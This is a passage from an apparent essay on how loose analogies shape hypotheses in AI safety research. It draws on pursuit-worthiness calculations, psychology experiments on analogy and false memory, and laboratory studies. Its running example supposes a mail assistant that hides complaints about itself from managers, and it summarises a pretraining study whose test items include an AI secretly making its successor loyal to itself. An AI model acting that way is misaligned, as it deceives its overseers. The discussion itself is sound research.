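p(H) is pursuing H, and P(H) is the probability that H is true before the research starts. The Aᵢ are the attitudes the researcher could end up with, which in the simplest version are accepting H, rejecting it and suspending judgement. U(Aᵢ, H) is the value of having that attitude if H is true, so it is high for accepting a truth and low for rejecting one. P(Aᵢ | p(H), H) is the probability that the research leads her to that attitude if H is true, which depends on how good her test is. The second line covers the case where H is false. C(p(H)) is the cost in time, money and other resources. Subtracting it assumes that we can measure knowledge and costs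 on one scale, and Nyrup isn't sure we can.

We can apply this to the mail assistant, using invented numbers throughout. Let H be the hypothesis that managers' decisions come to reflect what the summary includes, and let J be the claim that the assistant leaves out every complaint about itself. The researcher gives H a probability of 30% and J only 5%, and has not yet accepted or rejected either. One complaint in any summary would refute J, but J is hard to confirm, because if she finds no complaints, perhaps hardly anyone complained.

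| Result of the research | Value | Probability for H | Probability for J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it, if it is true | 100 | 70% | 20% |
| Rejects it, if it is true | −40 | 10% | 0% |
| Rejects it, if it is false | 40 | 70% | 95% |
| Accepts it, if it is false | −60 | 5% | 0% |

In the remaining cases she still suspends judgement, which has a value of 0. Before subtracting the resources it uses, her study is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 66 if H is true and 0.7 × 40 − 0.05 × 60 = 25 if H is false. Those resources are valued at 30, so the expected utility is 0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 25 − 30 = 7.3. Testing J by searching some old summaries is worth 20 if J is true and 38 if J is false. The search uses resources valued at only 5, so its expected utility is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 38 − 5 = 32.1.

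J is therefore much better to pursue, even though it is far less probable. This is partly because it takes fewer resources to test, but its low probability also helps. If she gave J a probability of 30%, the expected utility of pursuing it would fall to 27.6. In general, lowering a hypothesis's probability makes it more worth pursuing whenever the research would be more valuable if the hypothesis were false than if it were true.

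We can use the same numbers to calculate what an analogy could contribute to H. If the analogy with regents raised H's probability from 30% to 35%, the study's expected utility would rise by about 2. If an analogy with auditors gave her a ready-made method and cut the cost from 30 to 20, the expected utility would rise by 10, even though H would be no more probable.

The result for J depends on her having an open mind about it. Nyrup notes that the gain from research depends on what the researcher already thinks. If she had already rejected J, refuting it would gain her nothing, and the same search would have an expected utility of −3.9. If J is true, she gains 140 by coming to accept it or 40 by coming to suspend judgement. If J is false, she loses 40 whenever she finds no complaints and starts to doubt a correct rejection. Without this restriction, researchers could score very well on the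 formula by refuting absurd hypotheses.

Nyrup warns that the formula can look more precise than the guesses that go into it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) also weigh the benefits of pursuing a hypothesis, such as explanatory power, against the effort required. They leave this to the judgment of competent and impartial scientists, who can reasonably disagree, and they don't expect it to reduce to a calculation. Following Nyrup, they say analogies with well-understood areas are one of the things that reduce the effort.

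Duerr and Fischer prefer this approach to Laudan's rule of pursuing whatever is currently solving problems fastest. General relativity made little progress between about 1925 and 1955, when few physicists worked on it, and then flourished. Under a strict reading of Laudan's rule, physicists should not have pursued it in those years. Duerr and Fischer also consider a project particularly good if it will be informative whatever the result. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a lot from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it found the Higgs boson. The study of H meets this standard only if it is large enough for a negative result to reassure someone.

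### The failures that nobody wrote up

The drop analogy gave physicists a way to work on the nucleus before it gave them reliable facts about it. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) call this kind of analogy generative because it produces a research strategy rather than a prediction about the target.

Their example of a success also involves Gamow. After James Watson and Francis Crick published their model of DNA in 1953, Gamow proposed treating the relation between DNA and proteins purely as a coding problem. DNA has an alphabet of four bases, and cells build proteins from twenty amino acids, so an obvious first step was to work out how many bases specify each amino acid. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, which is too few, while triples give 64. Researchers could also borrow methods from information theory and cryptanalysis, and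 they began testing coding schemes on computers. Gamow's first guess at the code was wrong, but Ratti and Zuchowski count the analogy as a success because the strategy was fruitful.

Their example of a failure is Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices. They suggest that the crucial difference between atoms and vortices was the atom's internal structure, which nobody could usefully investigate with methods from vortex theory. Kelvin could hardly have checked for this difference in the 1860s, since J. J. Thomson didn't discover the electron until 1897. A generative analogy can therefore fail because of a difference that nobody could have known about when the work began.

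Ratti and Zuchowski apply their account to an existing comparison between developing drugs and building machine learning systems. Doctors often don't know how a drug works, but randomised trials can still establish that it does, so developers of opaque AI systems might use similar tests. Like the analogy with auditors, this one offers a procedure that people have long used and criticised.

They also observe that documented failures of generative analogies are relatively rare. Scientists usually move on from an unsuccessful strategy without describing it in detail, and philosophers still discuss vortex atoms because some of the theory's supporters were famous.

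Failed analogies are less likely to be recorded than successful ones, which makes it very hard to say how often the method works. Suppose researchers pursue 1,000 loose analogies and 50 succeed. If 90% of the successes but only 5% of the failures leave a record, a historian will find 45 successes and about 48 failures. She will conclude that such analogies succeed nearly half the time, when the true rate is 5%. To correct the figure, she would need to know how many failures went unrecorded, which she can't learn from the records.

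*The Material Theory of Induction* lists several well-known failed analogies, including seas on the moon, canals on Mars and the ether. Scientists once took these seriously, and the failures they didn't take seriously are mostly missing from the record. Some successes are missing too, because a scientist may publish a good result and leave out the odd comparison that suggested it. The recorded success rate is probably too high, but nobody can say by how much. A trustworthy estimate would require listing analogies as people propose them and following up every one.

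### What the team doesn't do instead

The most obvious cost of a hypothesis is the cost of testing it, which was 30 for the regent study. The study still had a positive expected utility of 7.3 after costs, but that alone doesn't justify running it. Suppose the team has 40 to spend, and the engineer who suspects that the assistant drops bad news needs 35 for her study, which has an expected utility of 25 after costs. The team can't fund both, so if it chooses the regent study, it ends up 17.7 worse off than if it had chosen hers.

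Nyrup suggests treating the budget as a fixed limit and choosing the set of hypotheses with the highest expected utility that fits within it. Peirce said that putting a hypothesis on the list of things to test commits us to nothing, but he also complained, in a passage quoted by Duerr and Fischer, that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while verifying each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money".

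### Attention that nothing has earned

A hypothesis can also do harm even if nobody tests it. In a 2009 post, *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a murder in Largeville, a town of a million people, where the police have no fingerprints and no witnesses. One detective suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane, since it could have been him. Yudkowsky thinks the detective has already done something wrong, even though he only asked his colleagues to think about a possibility.

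Yudkowsky's reason is that people tend to look for confirmation. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy, and Mortimer is the only one of the three enemies with brown hair. A witness reports that the person leaving the scene had brown hair, and the police decide Mortimer did it. If a fifth of the town has brown hair, the report raises the probability that he is guilty from one in a million to one in 200,000.

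He also measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Narrowing a billion possibilities down to ten takes about 27 bits. Another four bits raise the odds on the right one from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. So most of the evidence is needed just to decide which possibilities deserve individual attention. The detective in Largeville had none of the roughly 17 bits needed to narrow a million people down to ten suspects.

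The regent hypothesis has a similar problem. A mail assistant could cut off long threads, misread sarcasm, lose attachments or fail in many other dull ways, and the researcher chose one failure because it resembled a story about a palace. Yudkowsky warns against treating uncertainty about ordinary explanations as support for an extraordinary one. If the summaries omit important messages and nobody knows why, there is much more reason to look for ordinary faults than to suspect the assistant of ambition.

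Yudkowsky's rule seems too strict. An ideal reasoner could think about Mortimer for an hour and still assign him a probability of one in a million, so thinking about a hypothesis misleads only people who grow more confident in it as they do so. Yudkowsky believes that most people are like this, but his post gives examples and no data. People can also easily make the accusation against any view they already find improbable. Yudkowsky makes it against physicists who think there is a single quantum world, and many of them would reply that they have reasons for their view.

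Peirce's advice to test improbable hypotheses early if they are easy to refute doesn't justify considering Mortimer, because ruling out one arbitrary person gets the police almost nowhere. A five-minute phone call could establish that he was abroad that night, but they could check everyone else in Largeville the same way, and a million such calls would take more than 80,000 hours.

### Screening a thousand candidates

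Adding weaker hypotheses to a list also makes a positive result less trustworthy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers have 100 candidate hypotheses, of which 5 are true. Their test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses (its power) and 5% of false ones (its false positive rate). On average they will get positive results for 4 of the 5 true hypotheses and 4.75 of the 95 false ones, so only about 46% of their positive results will be correct.

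Now suppose they become less strict about where ideas come from, and the list grows to 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are true. On average, the same test gives positive results for 8 true hypotheses and 49.5 false ones, so only about 14% of the positives are true. A reader who sees one of these results without knowing about the list will trust it far too much.

The extra 900 candidates included 5 true hypotheses, and the test found 4 of them. But the researchers had to run 225 tests for each one they found, compared with 25 for the original list, and they got about 45 more false positives. The proportion of true positives fell because a smaller share of the candidates were true, not because the list was longer. If 50 of the 1,000 had been true, it would have stayed at 46%. So we need to know whether candidates from loose analogies are true less often than those from other sources, which is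 hard to find out because few failures are recorded.

Someone who likes loose analogies can reply that researchers should generate freely and test more strictly. The arithmetic supports this up to a point.

| Procedure | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 candidates, one test | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| 1,000 candidates, one test | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 candidates, false positive rate cut to 0.5% | 8 | 4.95 | 62% |
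| 1,000 candidates, every positive tested again | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

In an ordinary two-sided comparison of two groups, the stricter test, with a false positive rate of 0.5%, requires about 70% more participants in each of the 1,000 studies to keep the power at 80%. If the researchers keep the same number of participants, the power falls to about 50% and they miss about half of the true hypotheses.

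Replication is much more efficient. Repeating only the 57 or 58 positive studies adds less than 6% to the total, though only 6.4 of the 10 true hypotheses pass both tests. The researchers still have to run the first thousand studies, which would take one person nearly forty years at two weeks each.

Replication works this well only if the second study doesn't share the faults of the first. Suppose half of the false positives came from a badly worded questionnaire, and the second team uses the same questionnaire. About 26 false hypotheses then survive along with the 6.4 true ones, so only about 20% of the replicated results are true. Replication also can't help with a hypothesis that nobody can test yet, such as one about AI systems that don't exist. Its chance of being true stays at 1%, however long people discuss it.

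A remedy that takes less work is to discard most of the candidates before testing any. Suppose an experienced researcher spends an hour on each of the 1,000 and keeps 100, including 8 of the 10 true ones. The ordinary test then gives 6.4 true positives and 4.6 false ones, so about 58% of the positives are true. The team has spent 1,000 hours reading and avoided 900 studies. But if her judgement is no better than chance, she will keep only one true hypothesis on average, and the share of true positives will still be 14%. We can only find out how well people judge ideas in advance if somebody carries the ideas out.

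## Experiments on analogy, ideas and belief

The defence of loose analogies includes two claims that experiments can test: that far-fetched comparisons help people think of useful ideas, and that people can treat a comparison as a suggestion without starting to believe it. Experiments support the first claim, but only under rather special conditions. They count against the second, though less strongly than some psychologists have suggested.

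### The general and the tumour

The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a problem about a doctor who cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would affect neither. A very effective answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet. Only 2 of the 42 people found this answer, both with prompting.

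In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) first gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, all of them mined. A small group can pass safely, but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at once.

Gick and Holyoak tested whether people notice the analogy by themselves. They had 27 students memorise the general's story along with two irrelevant ones and then try the tumour problem. They told 12 students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of those 12 found the answer. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 found it, and Gick and Holyoak think that probably only one of those had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well. In another experiment, 37 students memorised only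 the general's story, and 43% found the answer before they got a hint. By the end, 76% had found it.

In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, a thesis at Purdue University, Bauernschmidt replicated the effect of the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that several studies found people use analogies unprompted much less often when the source and target come from different domains and look unlike each other.

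This should make us a little suspicious of analogies that come to mind easily. If people tend to miss analogies between things that look different, too many of the analogies they do notice will be between things that merely look alike. The researcher in the invented example may have thought of regents mainly because petitions look a lot like messages.

One possible remedy is to extract a general principle from the source. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, predicted that people would use an analogy more easily if they had formed such a principle, which psychologists call a schema. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, people who compare two cases may remember the cases' shared structure as a schema, especially if someone names it. Eliminativists recommend something similar when they ask for the general claim behind an analogy.

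### Loose stories and bad stories

Gick and Holyoak also tested a looser analogy. They gave booklets to 143 students, some of whom read about the general's attack. Others read a story in which the general must put on a parade that people can see and hear throughout the country, or lose his rank. He again divides his troops and sends them down different roads, but he isn't trying to overcome anything, and it hardly matters that the troops meet in the middle. Each story came with a note that it might help solve the problem.

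Of the students who read about the attack, 76% found at least part of the answer to the tumour problem, compared with 49% of those who read about the parade and 8% of those who read no story. Students who read the parade story were about six times as likely to succeed as those who read no story, even though the problem in it had little in common with the doctor's.

This is good evidence that loose analogies can give people ideas. But Gick and Holyoak already knew the answer and had written it into both stories, so they measured how often people carry over a solution that works. The researcher reading about regents doesn't know whether her source contains anything worth carrying over, and the experiment didn't measure how often such sources do.

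People also carry over bad solutions from analogies. In an experiment with 40 students, ten read a version of the story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of these ten suggested reaching the tumour by cutting or inserting a tube, although the problem ruled out operating, compared with 43% of the other thirty. Most of the students who proposed an operation thought it a dubious idea at best. This is how defenders of loose analogies say analogies should work, since the story suggested a bad idea and the students still recognised it as bad.

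In another experiment, students first thought up their own solutions to the general's problem, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another. Ten of these 24 (42%) then suggested spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 (14%). Spreading it out wouldn't work, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. The students had been asked to give every idea, including ones they rejected, so we don't know how many thought this one would work.

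Students who read a story also had fewer ideas of other kinds. Apart from the converging rays, those who read no story proposed an average of 2.12 solutions, while those who read about the attack proposed 1.17. Among students with no story, 28% thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who read about the attack.

Some participants may have stopped because they already had a good answer, even though the instructions asked for as many as possible. That would be sensible when the answer is right, but the researcher can't tell whether hers is. If the regent analogy makes her feel that she has found the danger, she may never consider misread sarcasm and lost attachments.

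### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Testing how well people judge untested ideas requires carrying some of them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by human experts and others generated by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before anyone worked on them and scored the research once it was done. The experiment didn't study analogies, but it tested an assumption that people who defend loose analogies usually make, that easily produced ideas are worth having.

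*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The paper also reports the average changes in the reviewers' scores.

| What reviewers scored | Change for machine ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
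| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers expected the machine's to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, at 4.78 against 4.13, but that difference was not statistically significant when analysed idea by idea.

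Part of the fall may come from how the system chose its ideas. Anyone who picks the few best-looking ideas out of thousands will tend to pick some that look better than they are. The same goes for a researcher who remembers dozens of historical episodes and writes up the most striking one. But nobody has run this experiment on ideas from loose analogies, and some of the human experts may have got their ideas from analogies too.

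Language models have improved a great deal since Si and colleagues published in June 2025, so the gap may now be smaller or gone. Ideas are probably still hard to judge in advance, because reviewers who score a proposal have to guess the results that reviewers of finished work can see. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that in early studies people found machine-generated ideas highly novel, but often less feasible or less well grounded than human ones. Ideas from court histories might well have the same strengths and weaknesses.

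### Cues that nobody offered as reasons

The defence also depends on people keeping suggestions separate from beliefs. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether a plainly irrelevant resemblance can change what people recommend. He gave students an invented crisis in which a small country faced attack from a larger neighbour, and asked what the United States should do.

Some students read a version with reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing held in Winston Churchill Hall. In another version, the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. The building's name had no bearing on whether to send troops, but students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention.

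A rough test of whether an analogy is serving as evidence is to delete it and see whether the argument loses a reason. By this test Gilovich's cues were not evidence, because deleting "Winston Churchill Hall" removes no reason, but they still influenced the students. An author can therefore be right that her analogy is not part of her argument and still be wrong about its effect on readers.

The students were giving advice about an imaginary crisis, though, with little other information and nothing at stake. *Do Textbooks Shape Attitudes Toward War?* (2022) found a similar effect, but it is a much weaker study and adds little evidence because it had only twenty participants. These undergraduates read different accounts of the Second World War and then responded to news of an invented terrorist attack. Those who had read an account centred on an enemy were more alarmed and more supportive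 of war than those whose accounts centred on allies or imperialism. The accounts also contained arguments and information, so the study isn't a replication of Gilovich's experiment.

### Remembering the conclusion without the analogy

A slip happens only if somebody loses track of where a claim came from. In *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, Blanchette and Dunbar (1999) tested how easily this happens with analogies. They gave 48 undergraduates a text about either legalising marijuana or using public money for sports stadiums. Half of the texts ended with an analogy. The one for marijuana described how the prohibition of alcohol had given rise to criminal organisations that took over the trade. Readers had to work out for themselves that the same was true of marijuana.

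A week later, 44 of the students came back and wrote down everything they could remember from the text. Of the 12 who had read a three-page version with the analogy, 9 included at least one statement that was only an inference from the analogy, such as that banning marijuana hands the trade to criminals, but only 2 mentioned the analogy itself. About a quarter of those who had read the same text without the analogy also made such a statement, presumably because the idea was already familiar.

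Students who had read a single paragraph did better. Seven of 11 remembered the analogy, and they were not significantly more likely than the comparison group to include an inference from it. These groups are very small, but the difference makes sense. Someone who reads three pages remembers the gist and forgets details, such as the fact that a claim began as a comparison. Research papers are usually longer than that, so their readers may forget it too.

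Blanchette and Dunbar then ran four experiments with a recognition test, reported in *Representational Change and Analogy* (2002). Participants saw a list of sentences and had to say which ones had been in the text. Some had been there, some were new, and some were inferences that followed only from the analogy. People who had read the analogy mistook these inferences for sentences from the text. In our example, a reader might remember the paper on mail assistants as saying that the assistants tend to shut out other sources of news, when it said this only of regents.

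*Falsa memoria de inferencias analógicas* (Minervino and Oberholzer, 2007) describes experiments by Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen in which people misremembered an analogy's inferences as part of a text, even when they thought the analogy was poor or the inferences went against their own views.

People can misremember a claim without believing it. Blanchette and Dunbar had suggested that analogies could change people's underlying knowledge of a subject, and Minervino and Oberholzer tested this. They had 120 psychology students in Buenos Aires read about a driver who hits a woman after somebody accidentally pushes her into the road. Half then read about a man who fires a gun at the pavement to scare someone and hits him by mistake. The second story says that the gunman is responsible and should pay compensation, which could lead readers to conclude the same about the driver.

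The false memories appeared again. Students who had read about the gunman were much more likely than the others to "recognise" statements blaming the driver. But within the gunman group, students who made this mistake agreed with the statements no more than those who didn't. A second experiment, which checked that the students had drawn the inferences, gave the same result. Minervino and Oberholzer concluded that the analogy had changed what people thought the text said without changing what they thought about the accident. This fits the 1999 study, in which the analogies had no significant effect on opinions, though a study of 44 people could easily have missed a modest effect.

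The result is only partly reassuring, because the experiment compared students who misremembered with students who didn't, and both groups had read about the gunman. If the story had made both groups blame the driver a little more, this comparison wouldn't show it.

Minervino and Oberholzer also expected their result to hold only for subjects on which readers have their own views. Anyone can form an opinion about a road accident, but someone who knows nothing about atoms and reads that an atom is like the solar system might accept that electrons circle the nucleus only because she thinks the author said so. In that case, a false memory could well produce a false belief. Readers of papers about future AI systems seem closer to this second case, since none of them has seen those systems.

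### Explaining how it could happen

A person can also grow more confident in a hypothesis just by working out how it might be true. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after having to explain or imagine it. Tešić and Hahn, in more recent work on explanation, describe this as a consistent finding.

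To explain the effect, Koehler proposes that people do the task by temporarily assuming the hypothesis is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they see the problem in its terms, interpret ambiguous evidence to suit it, and look for information that bears on it. Some of this persists after they stop assuming the hypothesis, and rival hypotheses seem less likely than before. On this view, any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

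This includes much ordinary research. A researcher might spend an afternoon writing a scenario in which managers gradually stop opening their inboxes, the assistant discards a complaint about itself, and nobody notices. Afterward she may find the hypothesis more believable, though she has learned nothing about assistants or managers. Yudkowsky gave no data for his claim that merely considering Mortimer Snodgrass would lead the police astray, but Koehler's review provides some evidence for it.

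Some increase can be reasonable. Failing to think of any way for an assistant to influence a manager would count against the hypothesis, so finding one should count slightly in its favour. But people can find an explanation for almost anything. Suppose she would find one 95% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Finding one should then raise a probability of 10% to about 10.5%. If she finishes the afternoon at 20%, nearly all of the increase is unjustified.

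Giving reasons for an analogy may have a similar effect. In related experiments, people judged how well pairs of stories matched. Those who had to give reasons rated the matches as sounder than a control group did, and giving reasons made them worse at telling a superficial resemblance from a real analogy. An author who adds a paragraph defending her comparison with regents may therefore come to overrate it.

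If confidence rises because people assume one hypothesis at a time, as Koehler suggests, she could take the easy precaution of spending a second afternoon explaining how managers might stay well informed, for instance because colleagues often stop them in the corridor to talk.

### Errors learned from fiction

Yudkowsky noticed people treating the plot of *Terminator* as if it had happened. Psychologists have studied a milder version of this, in which readers pick up wrong facts from short stories. For *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read stories containing both true and false information about the real world. A character might mention, for example, that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. On a later general knowledge test, readers gave some of the wrong answers from the stories, more often for obscure facts but also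 for fairly well-known ones.

Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tried to stop readers from picking up false information from stories. In their first experiment, warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. In the second, all students were warned, and some read stories written for twelve-year-olds, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. That didn't help either. In the third, readers checked for errors after every sentence, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. According to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the research, readers still repeated on the test about 5% of the errors they had pointed out while reading.

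The warnings may have failed because readers who know that a story contains mistakes still don't know which sentences are wrong. A label on a specific analogy is more precise, and a later section considers whether labels work. Readers also have some reason to trust stories, because novelists usually get facts such as capital cities right. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring Facts From Fiction*, found that reading a correct or incorrect fact in a story also affected people's memory for related facts that the story never stated.

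These experiments are about small background facts in fiction, whereas AI safety researchers borrow plots. A story might leave a reader with the wrong capital of Russia without convincing them that servants usually betray their masters. But the experiments do show that people can learn from a text even when they know it is fiction, and even when they know it contains errors.

### Speculation as training data

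Published speculation about AI can also end up in the text used to train language models. Developers first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and the text includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. If most of the AI systems in the pretraining text behave badly, the model might copy that behavior when it has to act as an AI assistant.

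This would add a difficulty that the harmlessness argument leaves out. Even if the origin of the researcher's idea doesn't affect how mail assistants behave, publishing it might, if a developer trains the next assistant on her paper.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about malevolent machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes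 situations, and the other's described them behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that an AI system taking it would serve its own ends against its developers' wishes. One question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, asked the model to design its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, and the invented documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether an effect spread beyond the situations in the documents. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

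| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues conclude that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment, but their direct test of bad examples only weakly supports this. Adding thousands of documents per question raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% in the situations the documents covered, and had no effect on the other questions. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the documents moved the model from a slight preference for good behaviour to roughly no preference. The researchers trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, so the six-point difference is hard to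 interpret.

The filtered model is stronger evidence, since removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter flagged more than 9% of the pretraining data and removed news, fiction and safety research together. We can't tell how much of the difference came from speculation, let alone from speculation based on loose analogies.

After post-training, however, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, and they cite other work in which some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models. But when they added the bad examples near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted through post-training. The benefit of good examples was more consistent.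 When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI gave 9% misaligned answers after post-training, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

Training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more widely, and Tice and colleagues found that their method of training on good examples didn't prevent this. They also point out that choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and that leading developers use more extensive post-training than they did. It is unknown whether the benefit of good examples persists in the largest models.

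The risk from any one paper is tiny. The invented documents made up about 5.5 billion of roughly 550 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), whereas a paper of 10,000 tokens would be one part in 55 million. Any risk would come from the literature as a whole. Staying silent about AI risk also looks like a poor remedy, because the beneficial documents often described an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it, and so discussed the danger openly. On this evidence, an author worried about training data would do better to describe how a trustworthy assistant handles a manager's mail than to leave out the regent.

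### From one reader to the next paper

For a slip to happen, one author has to forget that a claim was only a comparison, find it believable and write it down, and another has to trust that author without checking the original. Blanchette and Dunbar's readers forgot that a claim was only a comparison, and the people in Koehler's review grew more confident without new evidence. But these were different people in different experiments. Nobody has shown that readers who forget an analogy also come to believe its conclusion, and Minervino and Oberholzer found no sign that they do.

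None of these experiments studied researchers writing analogies or readers trusting them. The participants, mostly students, answered questions on subjects the experimenter had picked, and no reader relied on their answers. The 43 researchers who carried out randomly assigned ideas were experts, but that experiment measured the quality of the ideas, not what anyone came to believe.

Experts might do better than students because they can judge a claim about their own subject regardless of what they remember about its source. That would help less with claims about AI systems that nobody has built, because even experts have little to check those claims against. But unlike Blanchette and Dunbar's students, researchers can reopen a paper before citing it. We have to look at what they publish to find out how often they do.

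## Studies of researchers at work and of the published record

Kevin Dunbar, who tested memory for analogies with Isabelle Blanchette, also studied how scientists use analogies when no experimenter supplies the source. *How scientists think* (1997) describes the year he spent in four successful molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He interviewed the scientists before and after their weekly meetings and recorded the meetings, because he had found that they often couldn't remember afterwards how an idea had developed.

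### Analogies in the laboratory

Dunbar analysed 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. Two people independently coded every analogy. A remark counted as an analogy only if the speaker used other knowledge to explain or change a concept, so merely saying that one thing was like another didn't qualify.

The scientists used 99 analogies, or about six per meeting. The source and target came from the same organism in 40 of them and from different organisms in 57. Only two had a source outside biology. In one of these, a scientist compared a chance result from the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, to a monkey typing Shakespeare. Dunbar found two more such analogies elsewhere in his data. Speakers used all four to explain something to colleagues, and none produced a hypothesis.

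The scientists did use analogies to think of hypotheses in 23 of the 99 cases, but mostly by comparing one organism with another. A biologist studying a gene in the malaria parasite, for example, could search a database for genes with a similar sequence. If she found a clam gene whose function was already known, she could guess that the malaria gene does the same job, and often borrow the clam researchers' methods too. Similar sequences supplied 31 of the 57 analogies between organisms. The biologists had good reason to expect what Hesse calls a vertical relation, because a gene's sequence has a lot to do with its function, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that whatever reads petitions will behave like a regent.

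Dunbar also happened to record a discovery. A researcher was studying two diseases, one of the heart and one of the joints, each involving its own type of immune cell. (Dunbar changed the names of the diseases to keep the laboratory anonymous.) Everyone expected each type to go only to its own organ, but the researcher found both types in both places. The director asked what the cells had in common. People compared the result with a colleague's experiments, and later with a human disease, and concluded that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease. Until then they had assumed a single mechanism did both. Every analogy in the discussion came from biology, and it began with an anomaly, which is where Hanson thought good hypotheses should begin.

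A week later, and again after one, three and nine months, Dunbar asked the researcher how he had made the discovery. The researcher never mentioned the analogies from the meeting. The other scientists rarely remembered theirs either, even in interviews soon afterwards.

People seem to be bad at reporting where their ideas came from, which casts doubt on claims that an analogy "only suggested" a hypothesis. Dunbar cites historians who argue that Kekulé's snake played no part in the discovery of benzene's structure, and he suspects that scientists often add distant analogies later, to explain a finished idea. *Analogies Out of the Blue* compares analogies in psychologists' laboratory groups with those in their formal talks, and reports that the way people use different types of analogy appears to change as the setting moves away from the original discovery. So when the researcher in the invented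 example writes that regents inspired her question, she may be honestly mistaken. Deleting the analogy to see whether the argument gets weaker doesn't depend on her memory, because it tests only her text.

Colleagues at the meetings could also challenge a scientist's reasoning immediately, which readers of a published introduction cannot do. At one meeting, a scientist in a laboratory that studied HIV drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of those conclusions. If someone had slipped from "this might work like the clam gene" to "this works like the clam gene", a colleague who knew about clams could have objected.

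It is unclear how far these results extend beyond molecular biology. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that scientists at laboratory meetings frequently relied on structural similarities, whereas participants in many experiments noticed superficial ones. Experts may therefore pick better sources than students do. But Dunbar studied only four laboratories and had no unproductive ones for comparison, so he can't say that near analogies made the four productive. The meetings might also not have revealed an analogy that someone drew at home while reading a novel.

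Biologists also have an unusually large supply of near sources for analogies, since organisms share ancestors and a gene in one often has a relative in another. Dunbar considered the suggestion that distant analogies are more common when a field is young, and rejected it because his scientists were working on entirely new concepts. His answer is incomplete, because even a biologist with a new concept has thousands of known genes to compare it with. A researcher worrying about a type of AI system that doesn't exist yet has fewer near cases, though she has plenty for a mail assistant, including spam filters, news digests and other summarising software.

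### Near and far sources on a design platform

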